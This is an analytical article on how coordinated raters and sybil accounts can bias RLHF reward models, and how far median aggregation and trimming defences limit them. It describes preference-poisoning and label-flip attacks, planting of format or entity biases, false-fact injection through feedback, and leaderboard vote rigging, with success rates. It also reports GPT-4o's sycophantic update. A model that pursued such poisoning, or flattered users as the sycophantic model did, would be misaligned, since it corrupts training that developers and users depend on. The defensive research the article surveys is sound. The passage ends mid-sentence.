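# How far medians limit coordinated and fake raters in reward-model training data

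## How human judgments become a reward model, and who could bias them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers then use these scores to train the system further. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on judgments from people whom the developer mostly does not know. If some of them agree beforehand on what to report, or if one person runs many accounts, they can shift the scores in the direction they want. Taking the median of the judgments instead of the average is an old statistical remedy for bad data. How much it helps here depends on what the judgments look like and how many there are.

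### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model.

The middle step starts with a single comparison between two responses. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater (the person or account that supplies the judgment) picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one as one comparison. This record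 omits the rater's reasons and usually the strength of the preference. Some early projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each rater for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so a single dishonest ranking can add 36 related comparisons to the data.

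To build the reward model, the InstructGPT team took a language model, removed the last layer, which predicts words, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and a response. Training raises the number for the chosen response relative to the number for the rejected one. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

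A false report can matter beyond its own prompt because most of what the reward model scores is never seen by a rater. A reward model that has learned from the sky example to favour precise vocabulary will also favour it in answers about tax law. Developers want the model to generalise in this way, but it spreads bias as readily as good judgment.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step that the three-part account leaves out. If more than one rater has judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule, before fitting the reward model. The developer could use a median at this step, provided that there are several judgments to combine.

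### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the two responses have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

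Solving for the rewards gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P}{1-P},$$

so the gap between the rewards equals the log-odds of the preference. Suppose 70 raters out of 100 prefer A. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split gives 2.20. Only the gap means anything, since adding 5 to both rewards changes no prediction.

The training procedure finds this gap by itself. For each comparison it charges the model a loss of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Say a share $s$ of the reports favour A, and write $d$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$. The average loss is then

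$$-s \ln \sigma(d) - (1-s)\ln(1-\sigma(d)).$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - s$, which is zero exactly when $\sigma(d) = s$. So with enough reports on the pair and a model flexible enough to fit them, the predicted probability settles at the share of reports that favoured A. That share is an average of ones and zeros, so ordinary reward modelling averages votes regardless of who cast them.

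Lambert describes Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation, not a law of nature. The model can't distinguish between different causes of the same vote split. A 70–30 split might come from 100 people who all find the choice fairly close, from 70 people who always want short answers and 30 who always want long ones, or from 50 honest votes on each side, after somebody switched 20 from one side to the other. In all three cases, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85.

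### Paid raters and product users

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and chose them by a screening test. The researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. One person who wanted to fill ten of those positions would have had to pass the test ten times and then maintain ten identities in the same chat. OpenAI's contractor workforce has since grown into the thousands, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

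At that scale it is harder to know how many people are using a given number of accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade verified accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform for AI-training work, and on similar sites. Outlier asks new workers for an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details. Dealers get past these checks by borrowing the papers of someone in a high-wage country and routing their traffic through a home internet connection there. One dealer said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. Another, who ran a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts.

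These claims come from the dealers, who have reason to boast. One took 100 dollars from the reporters and never handed over an account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts, and the 40 blocked accounts support this. The motive was wages, since the same task pays far more on a European or American account than on a Kenyan or Indian one. The reporters describe nobody who was trying to change how a model behaves, but anyone who wanted to would find a market for accounts already in place.

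Product users are the other source. Chatbots offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has at times shown people two responses and asked which they preferred. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to evaluate its models varies by application. Product users don't have to pass a screening test or submit tax details, so extra accounts should be easier to create than on a paid platform. Companies can limit what each account contributes, and Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts per user ID. But that limit applied to prompts, not judgments, and a person with five IDs could have supplied 1,000 prompts.

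The two sources also mix. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, so a user who never clicks thumbs up or down may still contribute to the data.

OpenAI has documented one case in which a model trained partly on user feedback turned out badly. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these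 changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update because its offline evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

OpenAI describes a misjudgment about how to combine signals, with no coordinated group or fake accounts, so this was not an attack. The case still shows that clicks from ordinary users can reach the training of a widely used model and help shift its behaviour. It also shows a limit of any method for filtering out bad raters, because the users who preferred agreeable answers were, as far as anyone knows, reporting what they really liked.

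### Blocs, sybils and other sources of bad data

A *bloc* is a set of raters who report according to a common plan instead of their own judgments. Its members may be real people or *sybils*, which are fake or duplicate accounts controlled by someone who already has an account. The *bloc share*, written $b$, is the fraction of the aggregated reports that come from the bloc. If 20 of 1,000 accounts form a bloc, they are 2% of the raters, but $b$ is 0.1 if they submit a tenth of the reports. The share also depends on which reports are being aggregated. If the same bloc supplies three of the five reports on one comparison, $b$ is 0.6 for that comparison.

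*Honest agreement*, written $p$, is the fraction of honest raters who prefer the response that most honest raters prefer. It runs from one half, where opinion splits evenly, to 1. Published agreement rates give a rough idea of its size, although they measure how often two raters agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found a rate of 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data. An earlier OpenAI paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reported an average of about 73%, with a range from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient raters to about 85%. If two honest raters judge independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so if every comparison were equally hard, 72.6% would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.84. Real comparisons differ in difficulty, which lowers the average $p$ implied by the same agreement rate. In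 the extreme case, where raters are unanimous on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, the average is 0.726. A fair working range is therefore 0.73 to 0.84, though honest raters split close to evenly on many individual comparisons.

Bad data can come from a coordinated bloc of raters, ordinary mistakes, a rater acting in their own interest, or someone tampering with the stored file. It helps to distinguish these sources because the defences against them differ.

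Random error is the mildest problem. Raters misread, tire and click the wrong button. If $p$ is 0.8 and each rater slips one time in ten, the observed share falls to 0.74 and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The better response still scores higher, and more data makes that more certain. But raters can also disagree without making an error. Coyne points out that a developer can treat dissent as noise when raters stand in for the designers, but when they represent a wider population, the split is what needs measuring.

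A self-interested rater reports whatever benefits them. The contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for using AI to do work that OpenAI wanted from humans. Someone like that may not care which response wins, while another rater may care a great deal and exaggerate to get their way. Either can do only as much damage as one person's reports allow. The problem grows if hundreds of raters separately use the same AI tool, because they will make similar mistakes and look much like a bloc in the data, even though nobody coordinated them.

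A coordinated bloc of raters biases the results in a direction it chooses, and collecting more data does not remove the bias if the bloc's share of the data stays the same. Where honest raters split 55 to 45, a few votes change the winner, so a bloc that recognises such close comparisons can vote dishonestly on those and honestly on the rest.

Someone who can edit the dataset directly doesn't need rater accounts. An employee at a vendor, or an intruder, could flip the stored labels of honest raters, and identity checks would not stop this. A robust way of combining reports helps only if the editor leaves most of the reports on each comparison unchanged, and an editor who can choose which rows to change has little reason to leave them unchanged.

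### The middle report

The median of a set of numbers is the middle one when they are sorted. Suppose five raters score a response 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4.4 and the median is 4. If the last rater writes 1,000 instead of 6, the average rises to 203.2, but the median is still 4. The median stays at 4 if the fourth rater also writes 1,000, but it becomes 1,000 if a third rater does the same.

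The median is attractive as a defense against blocs because it tolerates any minority, however extreme its reports. But the example relies on numerical scores with no upper limit, and on five people scoring the same response. Most reward-model data consist of choices between A and B, so raters can't report extreme scores. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority's choice. It is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so it discards the vote share that the Bradley-Terry model uses to estimate the size of the gap between the two responses. When a comparison has only one rater, the median is that rater's vote, even if the rater is a sybil.

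## What a bloc does to a reward model trained in the usual way

If a developer trains on every report it receives and takes no precautions, simple algebra shows how much damage a bloc can do to a single comparison with many raters. There is no such formula for a whole reward model, so the evidence comes from experiments.

### The effect on one comparison

Let honest raters prefer response A to response B with frequency $p$, and let every member of a bloc with share $b$ vote for B. Honest reports make up $1-b$ of the total, so A's share of all reports is $(1-b)p$. The fitted gap is the log-odds of that share:

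$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{(1-b)p}{1-(1-b)p}.$$

If $p = 0.7$, the gap is 0.85 with no bloc. A bloc of 20% lowers A's share to 0.56 and the gap to 0.24. At 30%, the share is 0.49 and the gap is −0.04, so the reward model scores B above A even though 70% of honest raters prefer A. The order reverses when $b$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$, because A's share, $(1-b)p$, is then below one half.

| Honest agreement $p$ | Gap, no bloc | Gap, $b=0.1$ | Gap, $b=0.2$ | Gap, $b=0.3$ | Bloc share that reverses the order |
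|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.84 | 1.66 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.77 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

A bloc never needs more than half of the reports to reverse the order of two responses, and on a close comparison it needs less than a tenth. Long before that point, it shrinks the reward gap between them, whereas a majority label would stay the same until the order reversed. For small $b$ the gap shrinks by roughly $b/(1-p)$, so each percentage point of bloc reduces it by about 0.03 at $p = 0.7$ and about 0.2 at $p = 0.95$. Strong agreement among honest raters therefore protects the order much better than it protects the gap, which reinforcement learning also uses.

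A bloc can also vote with the honest majority. At $p = 0.7$, a bloc of 20% that votes for A raises A's share to 0.76 and the gap to 1.15. This makes a mild preference look like a firm one. Checking which response won would not reveal the bloc, because A wins with or without it.

### From one comparison to the whole reward model

The formula treats each comparison as if the model could fit it separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all comparisons, and it scores a response by features that many responses share, such as length, tone, subject or bulleted lists.

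The simplest model of this kind makes the reward a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$. Write $v$ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the comparison is $-\ln\sigma(\theta\cdot v)$, and its gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the weights, is $-(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot v))\,v$. If somebody flips the label, the gradient becomes $\sigma(\theta\cdot v)\,v$, so the flip adds exactly $v$ to the gradient, whatever the current weights are. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved the equivalent result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They showed that it also holds for reward models with linear rewards.

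Every flipped label gives training a constant push in a fixed direction. If a hundred flips are on comparisons whose responses differ in the same respect, they all push the same way, whereas random flips largely cancel out.

A comparison affects the weight of a feature only if its two responses differ in that feature, so a bloc's influence on the weight depends on its share of those comparisons. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 reports includes 700 from honest raters on whether to recommend a certain medicine, and 300 from a bloc on the same question. The bloc supplied only 0.3% of the dataset but 30% of the reports about the medicine. If 70% of the honest reports about it favor the right answer, the reward model learns the wrong preference.

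Yang and colleagues also showed that if feature vectors have length at most 1, an attacker who wants training to end at a particular target needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. Here $g$ is the gradient of the uncorrupted loss at the target, and $\beta$ is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. Since $g$ is a sum over the dataset, more honest comparisons on the attacked subject raise the minimum, but in the linear model, honest comparisons on unrelated subjects do not change it.

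### Experiments with corrupted comparisons

The starkest demonstration is the language-model experiment in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained a reward model from Meta's language model LLaMA-7B on a public dataset of about 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. They then flipped labels to promote the response that the clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, gave a success rate of 100%, where success means that the target scores at least as high as the responses it is compared with. Demoting the highest-scoring response took no more flipped labels than this. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack.

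The bias also reached the language model trained against these scores. Wu and colleagues tested a randomly chosen target that the model would otherwise pick less than 1% of the time. The attack's success rate was 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%. They had the resources for only one run of the language-model experiment, so these figures have no error bars.

They attribute the weakness to the dataset's limited set of prompts and responses. Many comparisons contain responses identical or similar to the target, so flips on them reinforce each other. The attack was less effective on their other datasets. For simulated robots, flipping 10% of labels succeeded from just over 50% to about 90% of the time, depending on the robot. On Amazon product reviews, flipping 1% of labels succeeded 60–70% of the time and flipping 5% succeeded 100% of the time, though a linear reward model resisted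 until 10% were flipped. A figure like 0.3% applies to one dataset and one target, and shouldn't be quoted as the tolerance of reward models in general.

A bloc may also want to promote a style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started from at most 71,600 comparisons and removed every one that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number in which the chosen response used bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same text without that formatting. They tested the reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in format, where an unbiased model should favour each version half the time.

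| Added comparisons, as share of data | Formatted version wins: lists | Formatted version wins: bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The last row corresponds to 500 comparisons at most. The set-up explains much of this seemingly alarming result. The researchers had first deleted all comparisons with the format, so nothing in the remaining data opposed the added ones, and the "bloc" had a share close to 100% on this feature. By contrast, in a set of human votes that Zhang and colleagues also examined, lists appeared in 39% of preferred responses and bold text in about 8%. A bloc would have to outvote far more people to promote lists than to promote a rarer trait.

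The bias got worse when the researchers trained language models against the biased reward models. The share of answers with bold text and lists rose, especially under methods that keep generating new answers and scoring them. Adding asterisks is easier for a language model than improving its content. Deleting all formatted comparisons was not a good fix, because it removed 57% of the data and produced a weaker reward model.

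A bloc's effect depends on which labels it changes as well as how many. In an early experiment in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. After random label flips, the model wrote longer answers than a model trained on clean labels on 57.1% of test prompts. After flips chosen to increase length, it did so on 73.1%, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). The chosen flips were also harder to notice because they increased harmful answers less, from 7.4% for the clean model to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after the random flips.

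A language model does not always pick up its reward model's biases. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted comparisons that rewarded favourable mentions of a named entity. In each round of training, the language model wrote several answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward. After three rounds, it produced the desired mentions on at least 95% of test prompts in the most extreme cases. But every attempt failed if the reward model favoured the planted answer over the originally preferred one less than 82.8% of the time. The format biases spread even when the reward model favoured them at similar or lower rates, perhaps because language models already write lists often enough for training to reinforce them, but seldom mention a particular company unprompted.

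### Clicks and leaderboard votes

In all of these experiments the researchers could edit the training file, whereas an ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and click on the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a user can still teach a model something false, such as the existence of an invented animal called a wag, and that a few hundred interactions are enough for the false claim to turn up in unrelated contexts.

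In their best-known test, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open questions when 10% of 2,000 training examples were bad. The researchers inserted those examples directly to find an upper limit on what feedback could do, so the figures don't measure what a user achieves with clicks alone. They also used models of about 7 billion parameters and training methods that have no separate reward model. General ability barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9% on a short knowledge test.

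No large provider would get a tenth of its feedback from one user. Hillel and colleagues respond by citing Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion of the training data. The two views are compatible if the attacked subject is rare. No honest user gives feedback on wags, so a million more honest clicks on other subjects would not dilute the false ones. If many people ask about a subject, honest feedback on it should grow with the dataset, and the proportion should matter again.

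Product feedback can also be scarcer than the number of users suggests. Meta trained a reward model on the "love" reactions that users can give its Meta AI chatbot's answers, but only about 0.1% of messages received one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). At that rate, an account that loves 100 answers supplies as many reactions as 100,000 ordinary messages receive. Meta combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and trained the helpfulness model on expert annotations. The other two models should limit the harm a bloc can do if the weight on the user signal stays moderate.

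Public leaderboards show more clearly how Bradley-Terry scores react to dishonest votes, because researchers can use the votes in simulations. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model. The obvious way to rig it is to vote for a favoured model whenever it appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) restates estimates from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) that gaining a single place this way takes over 10,000 interactions for a low-ranked model and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Most of those interactions are wasted, because any given model appears in only about 1% of match-ups.

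But the scores depend on one another. If model X has often played against Y, a vote that lowers Y's score also changes how X's results against Y affect X's own score. Min and colleagues simulated a voter who uses every match-up to help a favoured model, including those in which it doesn't take part. They ran the simulation on a record of about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging lifted a small Microsoft model 15 places, whereas some 27,000 ordinary votes moved it one place.

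With 1.7 million votes, each model on this leaderboard took part in about 26,000 comparisons on average. Few features of a reward model's training data can have that much honest evidence behind them. But neighbours on a leaderboard often have nearly equal scores, so a very small change in score can change a model's rank. For reward models, the size of the effect is less instructive than the fact that a vote also changes the scores of things the voter wasn't asked about.

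### Removing or downweighting comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested three existing defences against their own attacks. One removes statistical outliers, another removes the comparisons that the trained model fits worst and then retrains, and a third, called ALIBI, randomises the labels and corrects for the added noise. In the language-model experiment, none of them noticeably reduced the attack's success, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. On the Amazon data, with a tenth of the labels flipped, ALIBI cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%.

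Removing comparisons that the model fits poorly doesn't work when a bloc outnumbers honest raters on a narrow subject, as in the medicine example. The method relies on false labels fitting worse than honest ones, but in this case the model learns the bloc's answer, so the honest labels fit poorly and are removed.

Trimmed maximum likelihood, a related method with theoretical guarantees, fits the model while leaving out the samples that the model makes least probable. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate rewards when an attacker may rewrite any fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples. The bound on the error in the estimated reward parameters is nearly proportional to $\epsilon$, but only if the data cover every direction of the feature space well. This bound has the degree of coverage in its denominator,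 so it becomes useless for features that the data barely contain. Under weaker coverage, the bound for the behaviour learned from those rewards grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ instead, which is 10% when $\epsilon$ is 1%. These guarantees are weakest on rare subjects, where a small bloc also has the most influence.

A defence from October 2026 takes another route and does not try to tell false labels from true ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from the constant push of a flipped label. The length of that push is the comparison's impact score,

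$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert_2 .$$

Flipping a label turns $v_i$ into $-v_i$ and leaves its length unchanged, so the developer can compute every score before training, even if the data is already corrupted. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the other $N-K$. Soft-Trim-K keeps all $N$ comparisons but gives the top $K$ smaller weights.

Suppose that the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels. Yang and colleagues proved that the gradient of the defended training then differs from that of ordinary training on clean data by at most

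$$B_{\text{clean}} + \frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K},$$

where $\delta(K)$ is the highest impact score among the comparisons that remain. The term $B_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean bias, the error that the developer causes by discarding comparisons even if nobody flipped anything. The other term is the surviving attack bias: at worst, all $K$ flips are among the remaining comparisons, and each can push by no more than $\delta(K)$.

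Trimming helps only if it reduces the attack's effect by more than it adds in clean bias, and the theorem does not guarantee this. The paper's upper bound on the clean bias is $(K\delta(K) + S_K)/N$, where $S_K$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores. With no defence, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most $S_K/N$. So if the clean bias were as large as its bound, trimming would have a worse guarantee than doing nothing. Trimming can have a better guarantee when the discarded comparisons resemble the rest, because losing them then changes little.

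The experiments support this. The main one used 160,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes, with 30% of the labels flipped, which the researchers describe as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They compared the resulting model's choices with those of a model trained on clean data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The "penalty" in the table keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

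| Training method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works very well against an attacker who flips the highest-impact labels, because it removes those comparisons. The remaining 0.018 is the clean bias, since trimming clean data gave the same figure. But a targeted attacker chooses flips for their direction rather than their size. Trim-K removed only 42% of the targeted flips, and plain trimming did worse than no defence. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming adds a little. WDPO, an existing method designed for shifts in the population of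 raters, did better still at 0.103.

The bottom row shows the risk of treating a bloc as noise. A correction that assumes random errors was the best method when errors were random, but the worst when raters coordinated.

The results for smaller attacks are more relevant to realistic blocs. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted test on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, the methods with a penalty beat standard DPO on all three. With 5% flipped, they did worse because the defence distorted training more than the attack did. On the Reddit data, the distance was 0.015 without a defence and 0.030 with one.

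The developer must also supply $K$. If $K$ is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers varied the assumed $K$ from zero to 32% of the data. Trim-K with the penalty outperformed standard DPO at every value, while plain trimming mostly got worse as $K$ rose. The researchers could choose the best $K$ because they could compare each result with a model trained on clean labels, but a developer under attack has no such model.

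The theory covers only models that are linear in fixed features. In a neural network, the features change during training, and so does the effect of a flipped label. In a small neural-network test, as in the targeted column, trimming helped when combined with the penalty but hurt when used alone. Nobody has shown that the method protects a full-size reward model.

### Corrupted samples and corrupted raters

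Most of these studies measure an attack by the fraction of *samples* it corrupts. Wu and colleagues cite fake accounts and bribed annotators as reasons for concern, but their simulated attacker sees the whole dataset and picks the best labels to flip, whereas a bloc of raters can label only the comparisons it is given.

On a paid platform that assigns comparisons at random, a bloc can't choose which ones it labels, which is a serious handicap. If the attack on the harmlessness data really needs those 90 labels, a bloc that supplies 1% of all reports would receive about one of them. It could still flip other labels that help its cause, and in the robot and video-game experiments, success fell only slowly when the attacker had access to just part of the data. But flipping a chosen 0.3% of labels is a much stronger attack than controlling 0.3% of raters. Random assignment doesn't limit product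 users, who write their own prompts and so choose the subjects they report on.

A dishonest report also changes the data less, on average, than a flipped label. When a bloc member replaces an honest rater, the label changes only if the honest rater would have voted the other way, which happens with probability $p$. At $p = 0.7$, 90 flips require about 129 dishonest reports. On a single comparison, flipping 20% of all labels from A to B lowers A's share from 0.70 to 0.50, while a bloc of 20% of raters voting for B lowers it to 0.56.

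Uneven activity helps a bloc because a few busy accounts can supply a large share of the samples. *Cura* (2023) uses Reddit voting data from users who chose to make their votes public, and the most active 10% of them cast 86% of the votes.

Defences such as Trim-K need a limit, $K$, on the number of flips. A developer's identity checks might give it reason to believe that at most 50 of its accounts are fake, but it cannot calculate $K$ from this unless it also knows how many comparisons each account can contribute. If the maximum is 200 per account, $K$ is 10,000. Trim-K ignores which account made each flip, so it treats 10,000 flips by 50 accounts the same as 10,000 flips by 10,000 different people, even though the 50 accounts' voting records might reveal that they are fake.

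## The breakdown point of a median on a single scale

When several raters give the same response a numerical score, a developer can take the median, which tolerates any minority of bad reports. Unlike Trim-K, the median doesn't require the developer to guess how many labels a bloc flipped. Statisticians measure this tolerance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad reports that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far.

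### Replacing reports and adding reports

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis, drawing on work Joseph Hodges had published the year before. In *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that the thesis approximated the effect of a little bad data with a straight line, as a tangent approximates a curve. This approximation fails when there is too much bad data, and the breakdown point is the amount at which the true effect becomes infinite.

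Hampel's definition applied to infinitely large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber published two versions for a finite number of reports, and Zuo (2020) sets out both in *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median*. Let $X$ be a set of $n$ honest reports and $T$ the rule that combines them. In the replacement version, an attacker changes $m$ of the $n$ reports to any values at all, which gives a corrupted set $X_m$:

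$$\text{RBP} = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X_m} |T(X_m) - T(X)| = \infty\right\}.$$

In the addition version, every honest report stays and the attacker adds a set $Y$ of $m$ further reports:

$$\text{ABP} = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n+m} : \sup_{Y} |T(X \cup Y) - T(X)| = \infty\right\}.$$

The supremum is the limit of the shifts that the attacker can cause. If it is infinite, no bound on the damage exists.

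The addition version fits Sybils. Opening extra accounts doesn't remove any honest reports, so the bloc share is $b = m/(n+m)$. The replacement version better describes a paid project that buys a fixed number of ratings for each response, because each bloc member takes a place that an honest rater would have had. It also describes someone who edits the stored file.

| Rule | Replacement | Addition |
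|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | $1/(n+1)$ |
| Median | $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ | $1/2$ |

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With five reports, an attacker has to replace three to break the median. Some writers instead count the most reports that can be replaced without breaking it. Loh (2025) uses this convention in *Short course on robust statistics*, and therefore gives the median of five reports a breakdown point of 2/5 and the mean a breakdown point of zero.

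### Why a minority can't break the median

One sybil can move the mean to any value. If $n$ honest reports average $\bar{x}$ and the sybil reports $y$, the new mean is $(n\bar{x} + y)/(n+1)$. To make this equal a target $t$, the sybil reports $y = (n+1)t - n\bar{x}$. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) describes the same weakness when many machines send updates to a server, where one faulty machine can completely skew the average.

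If $m$ sybils join $n$ honest raters and $m < n$, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, whatever the sybils write. At least half of all reports lie at or above the median. If the median were above the highest honest report, all of those reports would have to come from sybils, which is impossible because sybils supplied fewer than half of the total. The same argument rules out a median below the lowest honest report.

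The median loses this protection at $m = n$. If every sybil reports the same huge number $L$, the two middle reports are the highest honest one, $x_{\max}$, and $L$. The median is then $(x_{\max} + L)/2$, which grows without limit as $L$ does. The breakdown point is therefore $n/(2n) = 1/2$.

Chen and colleagues use a more general form of this property, which is that the median lies in any interval containing more than half of the reports. Suppose 80 of 100 honest raters give scores between 3 and 5. Those 80 scores remain a majority until 60 sybils join, so 59 sybils can't push the median out of that interval, whatever the other 20 honest raters report.

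*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proved that no translation-equivariant rule has a higher breakdown point than the median. A rule is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the result. Suppose three reports are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and three more are 1,001.3, 1,001.5 and 1,001.8. Either group could be the honest one, with the other coming from sybils. The rule's results for the two groups alone differ by 1,000, but it must return one number for all six reports, so in one of the two cases the sybils have moved the result by at least 500. This minimum error grows with the gap between the groups.

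This argument works only if the second group is an exact copy of the first. As Davies and Gather note, a rule could survive if one copied number were slightly off, though such a rule may seem artificial. A bloc that can see the honest ratings can copy them exactly.

### How far a smaller bloc moves the median

Keeping the median within the range of honest ratings is a weak guarantee if that range is wide. Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) recommends a finer measure, the *maximum bias*, which is the largest shift that a given share of bad data can cause. The breakdown point is the share at which the maximum bias becomes infinite.

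Suppose 25 sybils join 100 honest raters, and every sybil reports the highest possible score. The median of the 125 reports is the 63rd from the bottom. Since the sybils occupy the top 25 places, this is also the 63rd lowest honest report. Without the sybils, the median would lie between the 50th and 51st lowest honest reports.

For a large group, let $F(q)$ be the fraction of honest reports at or below $q$. Honest reports make up $1-b$ of the total, and no sybil reports anything as low as $q$, so the median is the point where

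$$(1-b)\,F(q) = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F(q) = \frac{1}{2(1-b)}.$$

A bloc of 20% of raters moves the median to the 0.625 quantile of the honest scores, the score that 62.5% of honest raters don't exceed. The size of this shift depends on how the honest scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the shifts in standard deviations are as follows.

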